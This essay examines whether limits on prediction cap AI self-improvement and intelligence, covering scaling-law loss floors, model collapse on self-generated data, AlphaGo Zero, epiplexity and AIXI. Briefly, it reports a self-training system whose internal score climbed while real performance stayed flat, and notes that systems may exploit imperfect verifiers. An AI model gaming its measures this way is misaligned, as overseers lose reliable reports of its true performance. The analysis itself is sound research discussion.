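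No program can match the theorem's guarantee for every process. For any program that forecasts 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the program gave the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities were equal. A computer can generate this sequence, so its entropy is zero and Solomonoff's predictor would have a finite total loss on it, but the program loses at least 1 bit at every step. A self-improving system could build a successor that handles this sequence, but the successor would fail on another sequence made in the same way. These sequences are contrived, so they show little about how much a system could still improve at forecasting ordinary events.

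Solomonoff's predictor is therefore a standard of comparison for real systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats Universal AI, an ideal agent built on this kind of prediction, as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

### How quickly a forecaster learns a coin

A coin of unknown bias shows how fast the excess loss shrinks in a simple case. After s heads in n tosses, Laplace's rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as (s + 1)/(n + 2). If every bias is equally likely at the start, no other method has a lower expected log loss.

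Suppose the true chance of heads is p and the forecaster announces a nearby number q. The excess loss is then approximately

$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{2\,p(1-p)\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

After many tosses, the average squared error $(q-p)^2$ is about $p(1-p)/n$. The factor $p(1-p)$ cancels, which leaves $1/(2n \ln 2)$, or about 0.72/n bits per toss, for every coin whose bias is not too close to 0 or 1. The typical errors in the table are for the 70% coin.

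| Tosses seen | Typical error in the announced chance (percentage points) | Excess loss on the next toss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.0072 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.00072 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.000072 |

After 100 tosses, the forecaster's expected loss per toss is within 1% of the entropy. It falls by only about 0.007 bits over the next 9,900 tosses. Over the first million tosses, a forecaster using Laplace's rule loses about 9 bits from not knowing the coin's bias and about 881,000 bits from the coin's randomness.

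Solomonoff's predictor can do better than Laplace's rule if the bias is a simple number such as 70%, because its total excess loss then never passes a fixed limit. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are so irregular that no program can print all their digits. If the bias is one of these numbers, K is infinite and the convergence theorem gives no limit on the total excess loss. But Rathmanner and Hutter report that the predictor's expected total loss is never more than a fixed number of bits above that of Laplace's rule. So its excess loss per toss still goes to zero, although the total may keep growing slowly.

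Processes with more unknowns take longer to learn. In simple cases, a forecaster's excess loss after n observations of a process with k unknown numbers is about 0.72k/n bits. The excess loss falls to 0.01 bits after about 72 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, but a process with a billion unknown numbers would take about 72 billion observations.

### The floor in the scaling law for language models

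Language models offer the best-known attempt to measure a floor under the loss in practice. They learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers usually give the loss in nats, which use natural logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of many models:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

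N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The researchers choose the constants A, B, a and b to fit the results. If a is 0.3, for example, a model with ten times as many parameters has half as much loss from its limited size. Both terms would vanish for an infinitely large model with infinite data, leaving E, the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69 nats per token.

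The value of E, 1.69 nats, is extrapolated from a curve fitted to finite models, because nobody has measured the loss of an infinite one. Different curves can fit the same points and still have different floors. For example, $1.7 + x^{-0.3}$ and $1.6 + 1.1x^{-0.248}$ differ by less than 1% as x grows from 1 to 100, although their floors differ by 0.1. The fit therefore doesn't establish that E is the entropy of text and the other two terms are the excess loss, which would make 1.69 nats the ceiling for language models in the sense of premise 1.

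The original fit also had errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published plots and refitted the formula (Chinchilla was DeepMind's model). They found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the published constants. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained only a little over 400 models. The new fit matched the data better and agreed with the original team's two other methods for deciding how large a model to train. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the original advice on how to divide computing power between model size and data. That advice can be sound even if E is wrong, because it depends on how the loss changes within the range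 of the experiments.

Newer work shows that the estimate of E depends heavily on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while the Farseer formula gave one close to zero. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a different alternative. On one collection of results, both explained more than 99% of the variation. But in extrapolations to larger models, the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times as large as the other formula's, and in extrapolations to larger data sets they were more than twice as large. E is also an extrapolation beyond the data, so a formula that fits the data very well can still estimate it poorly.

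*Scaling Laws for Code* defends the near-zero floor with a flawed argument about long contexts. In practice, a long enough passage of code occurs only once in a data set, so the data contain only one continuation of it, and the measured entropy of the next token is zero. But seeing only one continuation doesn't show that only one was possible. Any particular series of 100 coin tosses is also almost certain to occur only once in a data set, yet the next toss remains uncertain.

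### The entropy of English

A more direct approach is to estimate the entropy of text. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English passage. From their guesses, he estimated an entropy of 0.6 to 1.0 bits per character, compared with 4.8 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent. Language models now do the same task. Their average loss on new text can't be lower than the text's entropy, so the loss gives an upper limit on the entropy.

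In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit. Assuming four characters per token, that is about 0.9 bits per character, which is close to Shannon's estimate. Losses were lower for children's stories and higher for poetry, so there is no single entropy of English. E likewise depends on the mixture of texts in the data. Adding more children's stories would lower E without making any model better.

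Floors in nats per token are not comparable between models with different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, because average token length varies. At four characters per token, Hoffmann and colleagues' floor of 1.69 nats per token would be about 0.61 bits per character. One tokeniser used in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) averaged 4.79 characters per token on web pages. At that length, the same floor would be only 0.51 bits per character.

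Context length is a deeper problem. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) explains that an ideal predictor that sees only the last K tokens has a loss equal to the entropy of the next token given those K. This loss falls to the entropy rate only as K goes to infinity. A loss floor fitted to models with short contexts therefore includes uncertainty that earlier text could remove.

Scheibner and colleagues measured how much earlier text helps language models predict what comes next. They gave four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters up to about 10,000 characters of web pages. With more context, a growing share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable. The loss per character was still falling at the longest contexts for web pages and Wikipedia articles, but it seemed to level off for poetry. The researchers could not tell whether the differences between genres came from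 the texts or from the models' training data.

*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) extended the measurements to contexts of up to about 131,000 tokens, using four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 500 books and 500 long scientific documents. The loss kept falling over the whole range without reaching a plateau. Each doubling of the context lowered the loss about 77 to 83% as much as the previous doubling did.

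For a coin of unknown bias, each doubling of the number of past tosses improves the forecast by only half as much as the one before. A forecaster soon knows almost everything the past can reveal about a coin, but in language, distant text keeps adding information about what comes next. Lufkin and colleagues explain that no model with a fixed, finite number of parameters can fully describe a source with this pattern. The pattern may also explain why language models learn much more slowly than a coin forecaster. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) links the benefit of more training data to how fast the entropy falls with longer contexts and how fast the correlations between tokens fade with distance.

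Lufkin and colleagues tested whether longer contexts help only by revealing a text's topic and style. They cut the earlier text into pieces and shuffled all but the last piece. The shuffled text gave less information about what followed, even though it contained the same words. Some of the loss may occur because the models were trained on little shuffled text, but the result suggests that order matters over long distances too.

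A loss that keeps falling can still have a floor. If each doubling saves 80% as much as the last, all future doublings together save five times as much as the next one alone. Lufkin and colleagues measured differences between losses. The entropy rate cancels out of these differences, so they cannot show how high the floor is, or even whether it is above zero. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued from Shannon's data that the total entropy of a text grows only with the square root of its length, so the entropy per character shrinks towards zero. Scheibner and colleagues found a much slower decline than those older data suggested, though they could not rule out a decline to zero. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) warns that such estimates converge extremely slowly and that the observed trend may not continue indefinitely.

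The entropy of text is therefore still unknown. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 give upper bounds on it for particular texts, models and context lengths, and none of them supports treating 1.69 nats as a fixed limit on language models.

### Small losses, large differences in skill

Even with a reliable value for E, we could not tell how much skill a model could still gain, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in a thousand gives the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 99%. The loss falls by 2.3 nats on that token but by only 0.0023 nats per token on average, about 0.1% of the supposed floor of 1.69. This gain would be hard to distinguish from noise on the loss curve, even though the better model would solve nearly all of these problems instead of one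 in ten.

Scheibner and colleagues' training experiment supports the same conclusion. They followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through its training. Its loss for short contexts, which depends on such things as spelling and grammar, soon came close to its final value. Its loss for long contexts improved much more slowly, and the gain was small. A model needs information from far back to follow a long argument or a plot.

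## Can a system predict better by rewriting itself, without new data?

A forecaster can have excess loss because it has too little data or because it uses its data poorly. Rewriting its own code can only improve how it uses that data. Benthall (2015) argued in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that this leaves too little room for an intelligence explosion.

### Benthall's four factors

Benthall was replying to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He treats better prediction as part of what it means to become more intelligent in any domain, including the domain of self-improvement. His model of a predictor is Bayesian. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it starts with a probability for each hypothesis H, called its prior, and updates it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data D:

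$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Dividing by $P(D)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and the predictor starts by giving each possibility 50%. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the predictor gives 69% to the biased coin and predicts heads on the next toss with 64% probability.

Benthall lists four ways to improve such a predictor. For each, he considers the recalcitrance, Bostrom's word for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent.

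| Factor | What an improvement would be | Limit | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Computing the formula more exactly | A perfect calculation | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed | Computing it faster | The hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | Starting with better probabilities | The true prior | Infinite everywhere |
| Data | Making more informative observations | None | Unknown |

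Benthall concludes that the barriers to self-improvement through better algorithms are "prohibitively high" for an intelligence explosion. A system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and how hard these are to get depends on its surroundings. He concedes that his argument is not decisive.

The ceiling on prediction without new data may be far away. Accuracy and speed may be easy to improve all the way from human ability to far above it. Exact Bayesian calculation is rarely possible in practice, since 300 unknown yes-or-no facts have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Real predictors therefore approximate, and a better approximation can make their predictions much more accurate. A system can also become much faster on the same hardware. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes a program about 500,000 steps on average if it reads from the top, but at most 20 if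 it keeps halving the list.

Some methods of self-improvement quickly stop producing gains. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and soon it would stop improving. But this limit applies to one way of optimising code, and a new algorithm may do far better on the same machine.

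Benthall also writes that a system cannot collect data purely autonomously, because it has to interact with whatever it is learning about. But a system with cameras or a laboratory could do this without human help, so his argument applies only to a system that cannot interact with the world.

### Can a predictor improve its prior?

Benthall claims that no agent can intelligently modify its own prior, since the prior is by definition whatever the agent did not learn from data. There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously: a predictor that uses its own probabilities to judge another set expects that set to have higher loss than its own. So an ideal Bayesian predictor always expects a different prior to make its forecasts worse.

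However, a bad prior often adds little to the total loss. Suppose the coin in the example does land heads 70% of the time, but the predictor initially assigns this hypothesis a probability of only 1%. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, it assigns the hypothesis 97%. Over an endless series of tosses, its total excess loss is 6.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that started at 50%. The excess loss is much larger when the truth is one of an enormous number of hypotheses. For the universal predictor, it can be as large as the length in bits of the true rule's program.

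Real systems can also improve their starting assumptions, or priors, by using old data. A forecaster might have records of thousands of coins from one mint, all of which landed heads about 70% of the time. If its program treats every new coin as unfamiliar, it predicts 50% before the first toss and loses 1 bit. A rewritten program that pools the old records predicts 70% and loses 0.881 bits on average, without collecting any new data. If Benthall replied that the old records count as data, his claim would be true by definition, but it would no longer limit what a system can gain by rewriting itself.

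### The data processing inequality

The limit on what stored data can teach is a theorem of information theory. Let M be some fact about the world, X the stored data, and Y anything that a system computes from X, with or without random numbers. The data processing inequality is

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;X)$$

where I is again the mutual information. No calculation on the data can reveal more about the fact than the data already did.

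Suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 70% of the time. One toss reveals 0.119 bits about which side the coin favours. If a program copies the result into memory but gets it wrong 10% of the time, the copy reveals only 0.075 bits. A thousand perfect copies together still reveal only 0.119 bits. A learner that mistook them for a thousand new tosses would become almost certain which side the coin favours, and would be wrong 30% of the time.

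### What happens to a model that learns from its own output?

Language models can make a similar mistake if they train on text that earlier models wrote. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, describes this process mathematically. Let P be the true distribution of the data and $Q_t$ the distribution that the model of generation t produces. The next model trains on the mixture

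$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. The new model, $Q_{t+1}$, is the one with the smallest excess loss on this mixture.

If the share of outside data stays above some fixed level above zero and the models can fit the mixture perfectly, they converge to P, the true distribution. With 10% outside data, the first model's distribution makes up 12% of the model's distribution after 20 generations and 0.5% after 50. So a system can train mostly on its own output and still approach P.

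Zenil finds that the models degenerate in two ways when they get no outside signal. One is that they lose diversity, because a finite sample tends to miss rare events. An event with a probability of 1% is absent from 37% of samples of 100. If a model learns from such a sample that the event never happens, the data it generates for its successors won't include the event either.

Suppose a model gives a coin a 70% chance of heads and simulates 100 tosses, and the next model adopts the simulated frequency of heads as its own estimate. If that frequency is 73%, the second model simulates its tosses at 73%, and no real tosses correct the estimate. The estimate wanders from model to model until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. Of the chains that start at 70%, 30% end at 0%, and a model with that estimate has an infinite log loss the first time the real coin lands heads.

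The other failure is drift. Each generation adds a random error to the model's average, and without outside data these errors accumulate. A small share of outside data limits the total. If each generation adds an error of typical size s, the accumulated error stays at about 2.3s when 10% of the data comes from outside, and at about 7.1s when 1% does. This limit grows without bound as the share approaches zero.

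Zenil's conclusion that models collapse when $\alpha_t$ shrinks to zero also assumes that the random error per generation does not shrink. But if the coin models doubled the number of tosses each generation, starting from 100, all their future errors together would reduce the average variability of the coin, $p(1-p)$, by only about 2%. The chain would stagnate instead of collapsing, but because of the data processing inequality, it would still gain no new information about the real coin.

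Zenil uses that inequality to argue that information about P cannot increase from one generation to the next. This is correct if each model learns only from its predecessor's output. A system that kept its original data could recover information from it that an earlier model had missed. The limit would then be the information in the original data, which may be far more than the current model has extracted.

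### Zenil's way out

Zenil proposes to combine neural networks with program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that reproduce the data. A purely statistical learner that has seen 2, 4, 6 and 8 may give no probability to numbers it hasn't seen. A learner that finds the program "print even numbers" also predicts 10 and 12. Zenil would favour short programs, as Solomonoff's predictor does. That predictor is uncomputable, so the proposed method runs a large set of small programs and counts how often each output appears.

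Zenil mistakenly claims that this escapes the data processing inequality because the preference for short programs is information from outside the data. The list of short programs is the same in every possible world, so it carries no information about which world is real. If the world follows simple rules, the only case for which Zenil claims an improvement, the preference can still improve forecasts greatly by making better use of the data. The proposal is more damaging to Benthall's argument, since it describes a change of prior that a designer, or a system redesigning itself, could have good reason to make.

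The argument also does not show that neural networks need program synthesis. Networks can learn general rules too, and the collapse results come from the lack of an outside signal, which a network can get in other ways.

### Which training loops have no outside signal?

Zenil argues that predictions of a singularity usually assume increasingly autonomous systems, so that $\alpha_t$ goes to zero. But a system can work without people and still receive outside signal. Zenil's definition of outside signal includes simulation results, feedback from an environment, and answers that an independent verifier has checked, so a robot chemist working alone would have plenty of it.

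Few real loops meet the condition. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that closed loops degrade, but no practical system needs to run one. The closest cases are models that judge their own answers. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, note that a well-known method of having a model criticise and revise its own drafts stops helping after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation in which nine language models mainly improved the fluency and style of their drafts, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

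A loop can also lose its outside signal by accident. If a learned reward model trains on the outputs it is supposed to judge, its errors can reinforce those of the model it rewards. Web pages written by AI could similarly degrade training data, although developers can limit the damage by keeping older data and adding new human text.

Zenil is less consistent about imperfect verifiers. In one passage, Zenil applies the impossibility results wherever no formal, executable environment supplies the truth, which would include most of science. But an inaccurate thermometer still responds to the temperature and not to the forecaster's beliefs, so its readings count as outside signal under Zenil's definition. Imperfect verifiers cause a different problem, which is that a system may learn to exploit their errors and raise its score without improving its real performance.

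### Can a program write a more complex program?

Another group of arguments concerns the complexity of the programs themselves. Yampolskiy reports a result by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney about a program that writes an improved version of itself, which writes a further improvement, and so on. The Kolmogorov complexity of the nth version grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. The reason is simple. Anyone with the first program and the number n can reproduce the nth version by running the chain, so

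$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + \log_2 n + \text{small terms}$$

The number one million takes only about 20 bits to write down, so after a million generations the program has gained little more than 20 bits of complexity. Yampolskiy infers from this that it could gain very little knowledge in practice.

Some critics claimed that self-improvement can produce no gain at all. *Is there a model for RSI?*, a 2008 post to the SL4 mailing list, includes among its arguments against recursive self-improvement that a machine cannot output one of greater algorithmic complexity. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample, which McCabe (2008) quoted in a reply on the same list. His example is a machine that copies itself but adds 1 to a model number stored in its memory. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many programs have a complexity below any given level, so some descendants must be more complex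 than the original. But the later machines differ only in their model numbers, so a gain in this kind of complexity can be worth little.

Mahoney's bound applies to a program that receives no input. A program that reads data from the world can gain up to one bit of complexity for every bit it reads. More importantly, Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A very short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would never finish in practice. A longer program that finds good moves within a second is far more useful. A comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes the same point about self-improvement, noting that one short program can simulate any other program given its description, but a machine built for the task may run much faster.

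Computability theory also limits self-modification. Chen and colleagues describe a formal result that a system cannot leave its "computational layer" by revising itself a finite number of times. It would need something like an outside oracle that answers questions no program can. For example, no program can determine for every program whether that program will eventually stop. A program that rewrites itself is still a program, so no number of rewrites will let it do this. This rules out unlimited problem-solving ability. But people presumably can't solve such problems either, so the result doesn't prevent a machine from becoming much better than people at the problems that programs can solve.

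A self-improving system must also recognise improvements. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. Zhang and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide for every self-modification whether it is an improvement. These theorems rule out a method that works for all possible programs, but a system can often judge the few it is considering, for instance by proving that a new sorting method is faster.

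In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. It could miss good changes if it couldn't prove they were beneficial. Zhang and colleagues report that current systems test their changes on benchmarks instead of proving them beneficial. The benchmark results are another source of information from outside the system.

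### Learning Go from the rules

AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, is the clearest case of a system that gained great skill without data about the world. DeepMind trained it in 2017 by having it play the board game Go against itself. It knew the rules but had seen no human games, and at first it moved at random. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

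The program improved by repeating a cycle. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search then used these suggestions to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind trained the network to suggest the search's move and to predict the actual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger.

This seems to contradict the limits on information. The rules of Go and the training program are short, and together with the random numbers used in training they determine the final network, so by Mahoney's reasoning the network is little more complex than they are. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise the same puzzle about AlphaZero in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Its network contains megabytes of strategy that isn't new information under either Shannon's theory or Kolmogorov complexity.

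But Go, like chess, has no chance events or hidden information. The rules determine who would win from any position with perfect play, so all of a beginner's uncertainty about the winner is excess loss, as with an uncomputed digit of π. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, too many for anyone to remove all of this uncertainty by calculation. Self-play removed a large part of it without violating the data processing inequality.

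AlphaGo Zero is also a counterexample to an argument that Yampolskiy presents as a possible proof that self-improvement is impossible. The argument is that a program able to produce a more intelligent one must already be that intelligent. AlphaGo Zero could not yet play superhuman Go on its first day, though it could learn to with three days of training.

Zenil accepts that AlphaZero improved itself, but attributes this to the rules of the game, which provide a perfect verifier. That is right, and it limits how far the example generalises. Mathematics has similar verifiers, because a computer can check a formal proof. But a system predicting whether a drug works has no set of rules from which it could derive the answer with little computation, and it would learn nothing about patients by playing against itself.

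### Information for a reasoner with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a system with limited computing power can learn from data. They consider all programs that can predict the data X within a time limit T. The best of these, P*, minimises the length of the program plus its expected log loss:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

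The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that a predictor with this time limit can usefully learn. The expected log loss of P* is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable to that predictor. Both amounts can change with the time limit, even when the data stay the same.

Calculation can greatly increase both. Suppose a pseudo-random number generator turns 256 random bits into a million. The output's entropy is at most 256 bits, because those bits determine the whole output. But if the generator is secure, a predictor with a practical amount of computing power has a loss of almost 1 bit on each of the million. Finzi and colleagues prove that some deterministic calculations increase time-bounded entropy in this way. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

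Such a generator creates only apparent randomness, but calculation can also create structure to learn. To show this, the team trained language models to predict cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells that followed a fixed rule for 48 steps, and the models had to predict the last row from the first. They quickly learned rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. On rule 54, which produces both regular and irregular patterns, their loss kept falling slowly as training compute increased. The team estimated that rule 54 had by far the highest epiplexity of the three.

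The failure on rule 30 shows what a system could gain by rewriting itself. The first row determines the last, so the models' entire loss is excess loss. There are only 256 rules of this kind. A program that tried each of them for up to 100 steps would have 25,600 candidates, which it could check against the recorded examples in seconds. Once it found that the right candidate was rule 30 run for 48 steps, it would predict every row perfectly. A system that replaced its neural network with this program would go from predicting almost nothing to making perfect forecasts, without any new data.

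A loss curve can flatten out before a model has learned every pattern in the data. Someone who saw only the loss on rule 30 might wrongly conclude that the data were irreducibly random. The estimated floor in the scaling law for language models could likewise include patterns too hard for those models to compute, as well as the true entropy of the text.

Epiplexity doesn't measure how useful the learned structure is. A system might learn a great deal about an automaton without getting better at anything else. The team's theorem on how much epiplexity data can have guarantees only that, for some data, the amount grows with the logarithm of the data's length. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments with neural networks.

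### Where AI research gets its outside signal

AI research resembles Go in that the code, the data and the random numbers in principle determine the result of a training run. The result contains no information about the outside world that wasn't already in the data, but researchers can't predict it without doing the run. A system could therefore discover better learning algorithms by running many experiments on the same stored data, and the resulting models could come closer to the best forecasts that the data allow.

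Some systems already do parts of this work, and Chen and colleagues regard Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as the clearest example. A language model proposes changes to programs, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. Its discoveries include faster code for multiplying matrices and better scheduling for data centres, both of which Google uses in its computing infrastructure. The language model can't improve a program's score through persuasion, because the evaluator measures whether the program runs faster.

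A-Evolve-Training, another system in the survey, managed the later training of a model with 30 billion parameters. People set the objective and the range of changes it could try. Over four rounds lasting several weeks, the system then chose changes to the data and training methods, launched the runs and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and ranked 8th of roughly 4,000. During the run, its internal measure of progress kept reaching new highs while its performance on the external target stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat high internal scores as evidence against a change. It could not have detected the problem from the internal measure alone.

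Chen and colleagues list the amount of outside signal such loops need as an open problem in the field. Developers currently add it case by case, and nobody has measured the minimum that keeps a system improving. That minimum probably differs between tasks. A system that makes programs run faster can test each attempt on its own computer, while one that forecasts epidemics has to wait to see how many people fall ill.

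## Does a limit on prediction limit intelligence?

Premise 3 is that a limit on prediction implies a limit on intelligence. Sotala starts from a definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which can also be stated mathematically. By that measure, intelligence has a maximum, but unpredictability is only part of the reason.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

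*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) treats every problem as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, and the environment sends back observations and a reward. In the paper's Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time.

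An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward, added up over all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, $V_\mu^\pi$ is its expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, as in Solomonoff's predictor. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They want the test to reward agents that follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts performance in decision-making as a measure of intelligence but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

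The score cannot exceed 1, because the weights add up to at most 1 and Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward is at most 1. They capped the reward to keep the sums finite without choosing how much to discount future rewards. The score would therefore have a maximum even if every environment were perfectly predictable. Unpredictability lowers that maximum, since no agent can expect to win more than half the rounds of the Two Coins Game.

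But much uncertainty has no effect on the score. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that an agent could hardly predict but that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Wrong probabilities are also harmless if they lead to the right action. In the Two Coins Game, an agent might put the chance of one head at 40%, and of no heads and two heads at 30% each. It has an excess loss of 0.03 bits per round, but it still guesses one head every time and wins as often as a perfect forecaster.

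### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It extends Solomonoff's predictor from forecasting to acting, with environments in place of rules. AIXI weights every possible continuation of each available action by its likelihood, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI gets the most reward on average across environments, but not in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty ten-dollar notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says yes. An intelligent player soon says yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

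Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI, the Universal AI, as the endpoint of machine intelligence. They don't use the score literally, because no computer can calculate it or run AIXI. Programs can approximate AIXI ever more closely, but brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power to improve steadily. The team also lists limits on any superintelligence, such as the speed of light, the time experiments take, imprecise measurements and problems that no program can solve. But they point out that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing. Their endpoint therefore supports the idea that intelligence has a ceiling, but gives little indication of how high that ceiling is in practice.

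Even the ranking of agents depends on an arbitrary choice, the programming language that defines K. For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the language adds at most a fixed amount to the total loss. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such bound. They constructed a language that gives a high starting weight to a trap, a world that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed routine but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it.

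An agent that keeps to the routine sees exactly what it would see in an ordinary world, so no observation lowers its belief in the trap. If AIXI gives the trap a probability of 99%, it expects at most 1% of the maximum reward from trying anything else, and it will stick to the routine as long as it expects more than that from doing so. The choice of languages can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or the score of any computable agent arbitrarily close to the maximum.

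The trapped agent also shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions. AIXI learns to predict only the results of the actions it takes. Its excess prediction loss on its own experience can therefore shrink to zero while it earns only a small part of the reward it could have had.

### Does a maximum rule out an explosion?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise far beyond the human level. A maximum level of intelligence would allow such a rise if it were high enough, although Hutter writes that a maximum would, at face value, make an explosion impossible. He doubts that people are already close to the maximum.

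He illustrates the maximum with worlds that consist of a single game. In a world of tic-tac-toe, many players already follow a perfect strategy, and nobody can play more intelligently than that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no existing computer could carry it out. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it.

Suppose the best program at time t scores t on an intelligence scale where perfect play scores 1. If one instead measures intelligence as 1/(1 − I), where I is the score on the first scale, then 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and the measure goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but doubts that a real explosion would accompany it. He finds the first scale more natural because perfect play seems a thousand times as intelligent as play that scores 0.001, not infinitely more so.

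However, large differences in ability can look tiny on the bounded scale. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, an agent that went from random moves to perfect play would gain at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, in universal intelligence. Hutter also suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a minute advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power, much as split seconds decide a race. Outcomes could then be very unequal even if the score had a low upper limit.

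### How the choice of scale creates or removes a ceiling

The same problem arises in Ord's example of a system whose reliability approaches 100% while its mean time between failures grows without limit. The table applies this example to a 1,000-step job that any failure would ruin.

| Reliability per step | Mean steps between failures | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 0.004% |
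| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | 99% |

Between the first row and the third, reliability rises by less than one percentage point, but the job goes from almost certainly failing to probably succeeding. The mean time between failures is the more informative measure for someone with long jobs to do, although further improvement soon stops mattering to someone who has only this job.

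Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. In chess, Elo rating and the odds of beating a fixed opponent are similar, because each gain of 400 points on the usual Elo scale multiplies those odds by ten. Steady progress in Elo is therefore exponential progress in odds, and either both measures have a ceiling or neither does. Reliability and mean time between failures are not similar, so whether a ceiling appears depends on which of them is used.

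Ord applies this to the time horizon, a measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work that METR tests, but it might still lack other abilities, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

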